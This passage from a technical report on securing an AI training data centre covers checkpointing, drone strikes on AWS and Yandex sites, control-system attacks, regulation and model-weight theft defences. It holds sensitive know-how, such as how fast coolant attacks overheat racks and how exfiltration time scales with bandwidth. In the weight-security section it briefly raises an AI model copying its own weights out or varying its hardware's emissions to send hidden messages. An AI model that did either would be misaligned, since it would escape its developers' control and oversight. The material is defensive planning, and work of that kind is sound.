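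The Llama figure is two years old and comes from one run on H100s. A GB200 rack has liquid connections and a shared backplane that an H100 server lacks, so its failure rate could be quite different. After the first few weeks, an operator should replace the figure with one calculated from its own records.

Saving checkpoints too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

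interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and each takes 14 bytes to save, including the extra numbers the training software needs to resume. Each checkpoint is then 7 terabytes. The table uses NVIDIA's recommended write speeds for shared storage and assumes that training stops during each save and that there are five hours between interruptions.

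| Storage | Writing speed | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, for 8 racks | 20 GB/s | 350 s | 60 min | 20% |
| Standard, for 32 racks | 80 GB/s | 88 s | 30 min | 10% |
| Standard, scaled to 139 racks | 348 GB/s | 20 s | 14 min | 5% |
| Enhanced, scaled to 139 racks | 1,077 GB/s | 6.5 s | 8 min | 3% |

An owner who bought 10,000 GPUs but storage sized for 576 would lose a fifth of the training time. Restarts also take time, even with fast storage. If the operator needs ten minutes to isolate a fault and reload the job, 4.7 restarts a day would use up another 3 per cent of the training time.

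Software can reduce these losses. NVIDIA's system can restart a job from copies held in memory, which are faster to save but disappear in a power cut. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving servers recompute only the failed server's part of the training step. Neither method removes the need for checkpoints on disk.

Saving a checkpoint every 14 minutes would produce about 710 terabytes a day, so the developer has to delete most of the checkpoints. Keeping only the latest is risky because some faulty chips produce wrong results without crashing, and the error can enter several checkpoints before anyone notices. Keeping one a day for a 12-day run takes 84 terabytes. Each copy contains the full weights, so the storage room needs as much protection against theft as the computing hall.

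### Technicians in the hall

A software restart fixes some interruptions, but others require a new part. If half of all interruptions require one, technicians must replace parts two or three times a day, or about 28 times during a 12-day run. Requiring an escort and a search for each repair would either keep guards very busy or leave GPUs idle.

Spare racks that are already running make strict access rules easier to follow, because the job can move to them while the repair waits. If the software needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, three spare racks, or about 2 per cent of the site's GPUs, would cover a typical day's hardware failures and let technicians make a single scheduled visit.

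Lenovo recommends storing spare trays equal to 2 per cent of a GB300 order on site to support next-day repairs. For 139 GB200 racks, 2 per cent would be 50 compute trays and 25 switch trays. Those 50 compute trays hold 200 GPUs that cluster software cannot detect. A GB300 tray weighs 29 kilograms, so one person could carry out four GPUs. The spares should be kept in a locked store near the hall and listed in the same inventory as the installed chips.

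### One tenant or several

With a single tenant, the whole hall can have one network, one cooling loop and one set of access rules. Guo and Tomlinson list the risks of having several tenants, including data leaks, side channels (where information escapes through power draw or timing), competition for shared resources, and deliberate attacks on power or cooling. A provider may also divide one GPU between customers, and if its memory isn't fully erased, one customer's data could be exposed to the next. For large training jobs, the provider can avoid dividing GPUs by renting out whole racks.

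Whole racks still share the building's cooling and power, so if a coolant pump fails or one tenant's load disrupts the power supply, neighbouring racks may have to stop too. Separate halls limit the damage. The GB200 version could have four halls, three with 35 racks and one with 34, each drawing about 4.6 megawatts for its GPU racks.

A shared cooling loop needs 13 large coolant distribution units, including one spare. Four separate loops need 16, because each loop needs its own spare. The three extra units are a modest cost in a new building, but dividing an existing loop means shutting down the GPUs and draining it. Factory-made modules, each with its own power and cooling, provide some of this separation from the start. ASHRAE says they can also shorten construction from 24–36 months to 16–20.

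If the core switches for all four halls are in one room, a single tenant can still use all 10,008 GPUs for a training run, and the provider can divide the cluster by disconnecting the halls there. A hall with 2,520 GPUs would take about 46 days to reach 10^25 operations, compared with 12 for the whole site, and about 460 days to reach 10^26. How well this works depends on the other connections between halls, since a developer could use low-bandwidth training to rejoin them through the storage network or an outside link.

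### Which later controls the layout allows

| Later control | Cheap if the builder has provided | Costly or impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding against radio emissions | A small hall, spare floor strength and few openings in the walls | Pipes, busways and cables already cross the walls in many places |
| Separate halls | Dividing walls, a cooling loop for each hall and one room for core switches | Tenants share racks, because nobody can put a wall through a copper backplane |
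| Metering per hall | A separate power feed and cooling loop for each hall | Tenants share busways, so the operator must meter every rack |
| Inspection access | Visible cable routes, a separate aisle for each tenant and one network exit | An inspector can't reach one tenant's racks without seeing another's |

Meters are among the cheaper things to add later, but they can provide useful evidence only if the operator knows which tenant's machines each one covers. Even if our leased hall has mixed busways and no dividing walls, its colocation operator can give each tenant a continuous block of racks when a lease begins and record which power feeds and cooling units serve that block. Moving a tenant during a lease would mean stopping its work, so the best time to reassign racks is between leases.

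## Defending the buildings, power plant and control systems

In 2026, drones and missiles damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Russia and Ukraine. The attacks set buildings on fire and cut off their power without anyone having to log in or get past the guards, and some owners were still replacing equipment months later. The example site is a less attractive target than most of these data centres, but it depends on the same kinds of transformers, coolers and control systems and has fewer of each.

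### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's status page. The fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power. Backup generators cover grid failures, but they can't keep a data centre running when firefighters need all power to the building cut.

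AWS first expected to restore connections within several hours. The next day it revised the estimate to at least a day, because it had to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems. It also confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that one had landed near a third facility, in Bahrain. AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to *Iran’s revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026).

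AWS designed its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centres, and keeps the zones within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can move between them quickly. This separation protects against an ordinary fire or flood but not against a drone campaign. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region became unavailable. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had advised in March.

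In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's statement that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers who had stored their only copy of data there lost it permanently. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

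### Yandex's data centres in Russia

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company. The first was at Sasovo, which housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI models. A fire there reached only part of the infrastructure, but the whole site stopped, according to the company's statement in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» ответил о ходе восстановления дата-центра после атак* (2026).

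The second strike, at Kaluga, completely disabled several modules of a site Yandex had planned at 63 megawatts, about three times the size of the example site. The third shut down a site of roughly 40 to 50 megawatts in Vladimir. It also damaged local substations and cut power to parts of the city, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

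Electricity problems appear at all three sites, though the reports don't give the exact order in which systems failed. After the Sasovo strike, Yandex warned cloud customers of a power-supply fault in one zone, and similar reports came from Kaluga. Anton Dautov, an executive at the firm Relevant, points out in Nakanune.ru's *"Яндекс" после атак* (2026) that undamaged servers are useless without power, cooling and a network connection. Photographs of a burning roof therefore don't reliably show how much computing capacity an owner has lost.

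Yandex's supercomputer Galushkin had 1,088 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* reported it destroyed after satellite images showed damage to five of the nine buildings at Vladimir. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, which relays an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, attributed the loss to the cooling system. Yandex cools its halls with outside air, which had supposedly carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits.

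Yandex then said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a reason to reassure investors, but only it has inspected the machines. Even by its own account, all three were out of use during the move.

The soot story is technically plausible, whether or not it happened at Yandex. An owner who cools the H100 version with outside air should fit dampers that close when they detect smoke. Closing them also cuts off the cooling, so the same signal should slow the GPUs or shut them down.

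Recovery took much longer than putting out the fires. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months, but it restored its key services only by late October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). For its file-storage service, engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then rebuild damaged files from fragments. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months.

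Yandex could not recover 2.84 per cent of the data its cloud customers had stored. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at perhaps 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data in the end, though some had difficulties for a few weeks. The founder of a small dating app told Reuters that he couldn't reach his backup because it was in the same cloud as the original.

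### What to keep in reserve

The owner of a new site should start by listing everything that would take more than a few weeks to replace, with a written delivery date from each supplier. For the example site, the list is fairly short.

| Item | What its loss would do | What to hold or arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Cut power to part of the site, or all of it | An identical spare, stored away from the working units |
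| Switchgear | Block power that is otherwise available | Spare breakers and relays, and a tested way round a damaged panel |
| Outdoor coolers and pumps | Overheat the hall within minutes | Spare fans and pumps, and pipe connections for hired chillers |
| Plant controllers | Leave staff to run the plant by hand | Spare controllers and offline copies of every program and setting |
| GPUs | End the training run | Spare trays for routine failures, and a contract for capacity elsewhere |

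The design of the power supply determines how expensive spare transformers are. If eight 3-megawatt transformers feed the GB200 version, a ninth can replace any of them, but if one large transformer feeds the whole site, the spare has to be just as large, and few owners will buy one.

Nobody keeps 10,000 spare GPUs, so the only realistic way to recover from losing most of the hall is a contract for capacity elsewhere. That contract is useless without a recent checkpoint. A 7-terabyte checkpoint takes under ten minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link, so a developer could send a copy off-site every day and never lose more than a day's training. The copy should go to another region, given what happened in Bahrain, and it needs the same protection against theft as the original.

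Next, an engineer should follow each supply from the site boundary to the chip and ask what would stop if each part failed. Drawings often don't show shared points of failure, such as two power feeds in one trench, both fibre routes entering through one duct, or two independent battery systems in the same room. The engineer should also check the firefighters' shut-off, as the UAE fire showed. If each of four halls has its own clearly marked isolating switches, a fire officer may be willing to cut power to one hall and leave the other three running. The officer makes that decision, so the owner should discuss it with the fire service in advance.

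### Distances, barriers and the emergency services

Distance is the cheapest protection against a vehicle bomb. The distance needed to keep the blast pressure on a building below a given level grows with the cube root of the explosive charge, so a lorry carrying 400 kilograms of explosive must be kept twice as far away as a car carrying 50. Bollards and ditches can enforce this distance on a large plot. A commercial building on a city street may not have enough room, in which case the operator can only strengthen the wall and keep the GPUs away from it.

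Transformers and coolers usually stand outdoors, where somebody can damage them without entering the building. In 2022, gunmen attacked two substations in North Carolina and cut power to about 45,000 customers (Stein, 2026, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*). A solid wall hides transformers from the road and stops bullets. Coolers are harder to shield because they need free airflow, and a wall too close to them will send hot air back into their fans. Splitting them between opposite sides of the building at least prevents one fire from disabling them all.

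A data centre may also be hit because of what is next to it. Yandex's Sasovo site occupies part of a former machine-tool factory, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes that nobody knows whether the drones were aimed at the factory or the computers. A developer choosing among existing halls should check for nearby military bases, fuel depots and weapons plants.

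These defences work less well if the local police first learn about the site during an emergency. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that a company's security plan doesn't settle how police, firefighters and dispatchers will work together. Mike Chapman, sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a great many data centres, suggests testing whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m., whether crews can get in, and how everyone will communicate if normal systems are down. He also wants a named person and a deadline for fixing each problem the test reveals.

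In our leased hall, the colocation operator should run the exercise, but the cloud provider and the tenant need to take part. Somebody has to decide whether to save a checkpoint before the power goes off, and the fire service won't know who that is. The participants should also practise a case in which police want to preserve evidence in a damaged hall while the operator wants to start repairs.

### Hardening one site or spreading across several

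An owner can spend money on making one site harder to damage or on dividing the GPUs among several. Stein, an investor, argues for several smaller sites because they are less attractive targets and losing one costs less. He thinks owners who count only everyday running costs will wrongly favour a few large sites.

Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of destruction in a given year. With all 10,000 GPUs in one place, the owner has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. If four sites hold 2,500 each and their risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one site rises to 18.5 per cent, while the chance of losing all four falls to about one in 160,000. The average number of GPUs lost is the same either way. Dispersal therefore protects the owner against total loss, but it reduces the average loss only if smaller sites are also hit less often.

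The risks to Yandex's sites weren't independent in October, when drones reached three of them in four days. A source familiar with the company's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that losing one data centre was tolerable, losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could threaten core services, according to UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. A drone also struck a data centre of the internet company VK that month, but VK reported that its services kept running.

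Dispersal harms training more than it harms ordinary cloud services. Slower connections between four sites could stretch a 10^25-operation run from 29 days to 39. If the owner lost one of the four sites at the start, the remaining 7,500 H100s would need about 52 days, which is still far better than waiting for a new building. Four sites also need four sets of guards, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

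Hardening is easier at this size than at a gigawatt campus. The GB200 version's hall covers about 680 square metres, so an owner could give it a thick concrete roof or put it underground. The coolers and their pipes would still have to be at the surface to release heat, and wrecking them would leave the GPUs intact but unable to run.

Governments and companies in range of hostile drones are moving towards spreading their data centres across multiple sites. The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but will now probably spread it across the country and may put some sites underground, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, the firm leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned.

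In June 2026 Yandex presented campuses of up to 180 megawatts, with several data centres sharing external infrastructure, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026). But at the end of October it told investors that it was moving to a more distributed model.

For a 10,000-GPU training site far from any war, one well-protected building with off-site checkpoints is probably better than splitting the GPUs between locations. Splitting makes more sense if the GPUs serve customers, because separate copies of a finished model can run in different places without exchanging results at every step.

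### Who may bring down a drone

In the United States a drone is legally an aircraft, and deliberately damaging one is a federal crime. Communications law also prohibits jamming its radio link. An operator may watch for drones with cameras and microphones, or with radar if it has the necessary radio licence. But four federal bodies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, warned in a 2020 advisory that using receivers to read the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretapping laws.

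Until December 2025, only a few federal departments could lawfully disable a threatening drone. That month Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence bill, which lets state and local police disable a drone that poses a credible threat if they have completed federal training and use federally approved equipment. The Act gives private guards no such power, so the operator of the example site should ask whether the local police have trained officers and how soon they could arrive. In many places, they would arrive long after the drone had left.

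The United Kingdom has similar restrictions. Jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and destroying an aircraft in flight is a serious crime. A 2021 act allows police to order a pilot to land a drone, and lets senior officers authorise interference with a drone to prevent certain offences. In either country, a data-centre guard should record the time and the drone's direction and appearance, call the police, and check the roof and grounds afterwards in case it dropped something.

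These powers are suited to stopping drones flown by a hobbyist, a spy or a single criminal. Military drones that follow a programmed route may have no radio link to jam. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones over 16 regions and Crimea on the night of the Vladimir strike, but others reached the data centre.

### Attacks through the control systems

An intruder in another country can also shut down the site by breaking into the operational technology (OT) that runs its power and cooling. Someone with access to the cooling controls could stop the pumps, turn off the outdoor fans or send false temperature readings to the operators. An intruder could also misuse safety equipment, for example by faking a leak alarm to close the automatic valves that limit coolant leaks.

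How long the operator has depends mainly on the amount of liquid that can absorb the heat:

seconds available = 4.2 × litres of coolant × permitted warming in °C ÷ kilowatts of heat

Each rack in the GB200 version puts 115 kilowatts of heat into the coolant, or about 16,000 kilowatts for the whole site. The table assumes 30 litres of coolant in each rack and 60,000 litres in all the site's cooling circuits.

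| What the intruder does | Coolant absorbing the heat | Permitted warming | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the flow through a rack | 30 litres | 20°C | 22 seconds |
| Turns off the outdoor fans | 60,000 litres | 20°C | 5 minutes |
| Turns off the outdoor fans on a hot day | 60,000 litres | 5°C | 79 seconds |
| Turns off the outdoor fans, with a storage tank | 260,000 litres | 20°C | 23 minutes |

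The 22 seconds is an overestimate, because coolant that isn't moving heats up fastest right next to the chip. GPUs slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, so stopping the coolant would probably crash the training job rather than ruin a hall full of chips. An intruder who wanted to damage the hardware might do better to make the water too cold, so that moisture from the air would condense on pipes and drip onto the electronics.

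Nobody can diagnose a cyberattack in 22 seconds, so each pump controller should keep its pump running at the last safe speed if it loses contact with the central system. The pumps should run on battery power. A simple thermostat, wired directly to the equipment with no network connection, should be able to turn on the fans and reduce the load whatever the software reports. Given five minutes, a technician on site could start the fans by hand, but only if they had practised. A tank holding another 200,000 litres, about the volume of a small swimming pool, gives people time to work out what has happened.

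Manual control has helped operators recover from a cyberattack before. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A fully automated plant whose staff no longer remembered how to run it manually would have taken longer to recover.

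To keep intruders out, the operator should give the control systems their own switches, accounts and administrator passwords, separate from the office network and from anything a tenant can reach. Power, cooling and each hall should have separate networks, so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the others. Maintenance firms often have a permanent remote connection to the equipment they maintain. The operator should keep this connection off by default, open it for a specific job through a monitored computer, and close it afterwards.

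The link between the building management system and the GPU cluster needs particular care. A tenant has good reason to want temperature readings and leak alarms, and a one-way gateway can send these to the cluster while physically preventing any command from coming back. If the cluster must send requests, such as a warning that load is about to rise, the plant's controllers should accept only a short list of them and refuse any setting outside safe limits.

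State hackers are a realistic concern. US agencies have assessed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has positioned itself inside the networks of American critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Police1 cautions that this isn't evidence of a threat to any particular data centre. There is still little guidance specific to AI sites. NIST's July workshop on AI data-centre security (NIST, 2026) had a session on OT, construction and physical security, but Guo and Tomlinson's draft doesn't cover those topics.

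### Critical-infrastructure status in the UK and the EU

The UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This status gives operators closer contact with government security experts and priority for help in an emergency, but it doesn't impose legal duties by itself.

The duties come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Both versions of the example site, at 14.0 and 18.3 megawatts, exceed both thresholds. Operators must give the regulator information about themselves, take proportionate measures against risks to their systems, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.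 The main duties depend on further regulations, so an operator should check which duties are in force.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to data-centre service providers with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million, regardless of how many megawatts they use. The operator of a 20-megawatt site would almost certainly exceed both financial thresholds. A cloud provider renting out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would take in about $175 million a year, which makes it a large company and therefore an "essential entity", subject to regular inspections. A smaller colocation operator may be an "important entity", which regulators normally inspect only after they see signs of a problem.

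A 2024 regulation sets out what NIS2 requires of data-centre and cloud providers. They must protect against failures of power and other utilities and against physical threats such as fire and sabotage, and they must control access to the perimeter. Much of the work on spares, barriers and control networks is therefore already required by law in the EU.

| Regime | Threshold | Example site |
|---|---|---|
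| UK bill, site serving customers | 1 MW of IT load | Covered |
| UK bill, site for the owner's own use | 10 MW of IT load | Covered |
| EU NIS2, data-centre or cloud provider | Company size | Almost certainly covered |
| EU NIS2, in-house data centre | Not a data-centre service | Covered only if the owner falls under NIS2 for another reason |

An AI developer that owns its building and trains only its own models could therefore have duties in the UK but none as a data-centre provider in the EU, even though the building would be equally easy to damage in either.

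A second EU directive, on the resilience of critical entities, deals more directly with physical attack. It required member states to identify their critical entities by July 2026, but it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers them. Individual countries can go further. Germany's ordinance on critical infrastructure, as amended in 2021, set the threshold for colocation sites at 3.5 megawatts of contracted power, well below the load of our leased hall.

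### Who should defend a site against a state

Many operators would object that they can't be expected to do all this, because a company can stop burglars and survive a fire but can't run an air defence system. Connor Martin makes a version of this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Data centres are large and can't be moved or easily hidden, and he concludes that no cloud provider in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the attacks won't happen again. The events of 2026 support him, since AWS lost a region despite having better redundancy than the example site could ever afford.

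Governments have divided responsibility for defence between the state and owners in different ways. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, the UAE authorities are considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, so the state would share in both the design and the defence. Russia has given owners more of the responsibility. In August, President Putin gave the state power to take control of critically important infrastructure that is poorly protected against drones. In November, he ordered commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for approved services that must stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns.

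At the example site, a 10 per cent reserve would be 1,000 GPUs. If they had to stand idle, the owner would lose about $17.5 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The reserve can keep payment and map services working after a strike, but it does not protect the site from drones.

The Police1 article proposes, more modestly, that US operators help local police with training, exercises and equipment. This seems fair, since a company with sites in several states may depend on a police department with only a handful of officers on duty. Contracts can also shift the cost of an attack. Yandex amended its user agreement to exclude liability for drone strikes, so customers without a backup bear more of the loss.

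A sensible division would make the operator responsible for fires, intruders, control-system security and a tested plan for losing the whole building. Police would deal with lone drones and armed attackers, and the armed forces with anything larger. A country under attack will protect its power stations and military bases before a 20-megawatt data hall, so the operator should plan on having no air defence.

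## Protecting model weights and hardware from theft and tampering

A well-planned theft of model weights is harder to notice than a drone strike, because the developer still has the original and the data centre keeps running. Attackers who alter hardware also have reason to hide the changes, since the hardware is most useful to them while its owner still trusts it. The owner has to decide early which attackers to plan for, because the measures needed to stop a state's spies would be a waste of money against a burglar.

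### Choosing the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It also sets out the usual scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL5 measures in the table come from a 2026 draft standard.

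| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What changes at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | The developer relies on a cloud provider's ordinary building security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards admit only authorised people and log visitors; weights stay on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Guards or locks protect the site at all times; staff sweep it for intruders and hidden devices; weights have dedicated machines |
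| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated weight storage, basic protection against leaking radio signals, no personal devices nearby, hardware that limits how fast data leaves |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connection, government-style secure rooms, shielded racks, two-person access |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In our leased hall, employees of the colocation operator, the cloud provider and several maintenance firms can get close to the servers, so SL3 is a sensible minimum.

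Deciding whether to go further is harder. The draft standard describes the SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations on the H100 version of the example site costs about $14 million, so a state with enough chips could train its own model for far less. But RAND notes that states reuse their hacking tools and spy networks, which makes each additional theft much cheaper than the total budget suggests. A state may also lack the chips, or want a model built with methods it doesn't know. SL3 is probably enough for an ordinary commercial model, but a model that can automate AI research, the draft's main example, would justify SL5.

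The evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what criminals and insiders can do, but they agreed much less about what states can do and differed widely on side-channel attacks. Most operations by the best-resourced states never become public, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

Securing the data centre doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. According to the talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

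### A network with no outside connection

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe how to build defences against the strongest attackers. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists. Version 0.1, a draft published in March 2026, adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

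The developer's most sensitive work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may cover several buildings, including offices, but each must meet the same standard. Traffic between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

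This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Any machine that needs direct access to the protected weights, whether for training, fine-tuning or running the model, must be in one. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so researchers can't write and test code interactively. They can experiment more freely on the rest of the air-gapped network, where machines have no direct access to the weights.

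Each enclave must fit inside one physical facility. A 10,000-GPU site can meet this requirement because a single hall can hold the whole cluster. During training, the entire hall becomes an enclave, since every GPU handles part of the model.

Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where software checks it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People review what the software flags. The checks matter because an air gap doesn't stop an attack hidden in the training data.

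### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weight enclaves also have a physical limit on outgoing data. The time needed to copy a model is

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

A 500-billion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter uses two bytes. A thief could copy it in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

| Outgoing limit | Weights reduced to 4 bits each, 250 GB | Full weights, 1 TB | Training checkpoint, 7 TB |
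|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours | 16 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 9.3 days | 65 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 23 days | 93 days | 648 days |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 231 days | 2.5 years | 18 years |

Thiergart and colleagues leave the bandwidth limit to each developer, who should base it on the smallest copy worth stealing. A thief who can run code in the enclave could store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the transfer time from 93 days to 23, usually with only a small loss of quality. The limit must also apply to the combined traffic of all exits, because ten links at 1 megabit a second carry as much as one at 10.

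The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as hardware enforces it and administrators can't change it in software. It also applies no matter who or what does the copying. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures aimed specifically at such models.

A limit of 1 megabit a second still lets out 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is ample for logs and test results from a training run. Serving customers requires much more bandwidth. If each of the 10,000 GPUs produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, the site would need to send out 320 megabits a second. A thief using that capacity could take the 1-terabyte model in about seven hours. The draft's remedies include removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave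 the enclave.

Small secrets can leak easily over any network connection fast enough to be useful. A 1-megabyte file of training code takes eight seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, and RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. A drive holding the full weights also fits in a pocket, so guards must search people and account for every disk.

### Training across sites

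The draft prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings. Transfers too large for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions rule out ordinary training across sites and make low-bandwidth methods much harder to use.

DiLoCo, a low-bandwidth training method from Google DeepMind, originally had each site train for 500 steps before the sites combined their results. At five seconds a step, the sites would exchange results about every 42 minutes. If a courier carried the results once a day instead, each site would train for more than 17,000 steps between exchanges, and the separate copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine well. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges by disk for reinforcement learning, but call the idea speculative.

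The rule also changes how the developer makes backups. At 1 megabit a second, the daily off-site checkpoint would take 648 days to send, so a courier would have to carry it on a disk. The disk would have to be encrypted, with the key kept elsewhere, and the receiving site would need equally strong protection.

### Secure rooms and shielded racks

The draft bases its rooms on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and openings for pipes, power or air must not weaken it. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. All equipment connects by cable, and staff must remove or disable any wireless hardware.

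Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. A hall full of running servers is more like material in the open. Few police forces could promise to arrive within five minutes, so the site would need its own guards.

Electronics also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The US government calls the study and prevention of such leaks TEMPEST. The draft calls for radio shielding around the room and dedicated power equipment to stop anyone from learning about the computation through the power line. It also raises the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message.

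Racks in weight enclaves also need their own shielding, designed to reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. In the GB200 version, all 139 GPU racks would need it, and every coolant pipe, power bar and network cable would have to pass through the shield without letting signals escape. The H100 racks would need metal honeycomb vents that let air through but block radio waves. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels, so an owner should settle this before ordering them.

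### Staff and vetting

The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access they give to the model and its critical infrastructure. Everyone completes a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. Investigators also interview people at the two highest levels and their references. The developer rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. Restrictions increase with each level, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to limits on future employment.

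Only SenL-5 staff may enter a secure room without an escort, and two authorised people must be present. Keeping people inside the hall around the clock would take at least ten SenL-5 staff, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The spare racks described earlier would reduce that number considerably by letting technicians save repairs for one daily visit.

The two-person rule forces a hostile state to recruit two insiders instead of one. Suppose 30 people have access and the state has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of them, independently. Its chance of recruiting at least one is 26 per cent, but its chance of recruiting at least two is less than 4 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is optimistic, because a state that already has one insider will try to recruit a second. Some operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them SenL-5, which protects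 against an insider who works remotely.

A private employer can't match the vetting behind a government security clearance. It may use only records it can lawfully obtain, which are unlikely to include what an intelligence service knows about an applicant's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, an agreement to share information or a new law. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

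In our leased hall, the colocation operator's electricians and guards would also need SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort. Many of them work at several sites and may not accept a tenant's questions about their private lives. The tenant should agree on vetting with the operator before signing the lease, because the operator has little reason to accept it later.

### Attacks below the operating system

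A spy may not need to enter the hall if they can reach the management plane, the controllers and networks administrators use to run the servers. The H100 version has 1,250 of these controllers and the GB200 version has about 2,500, one in each compute tray.

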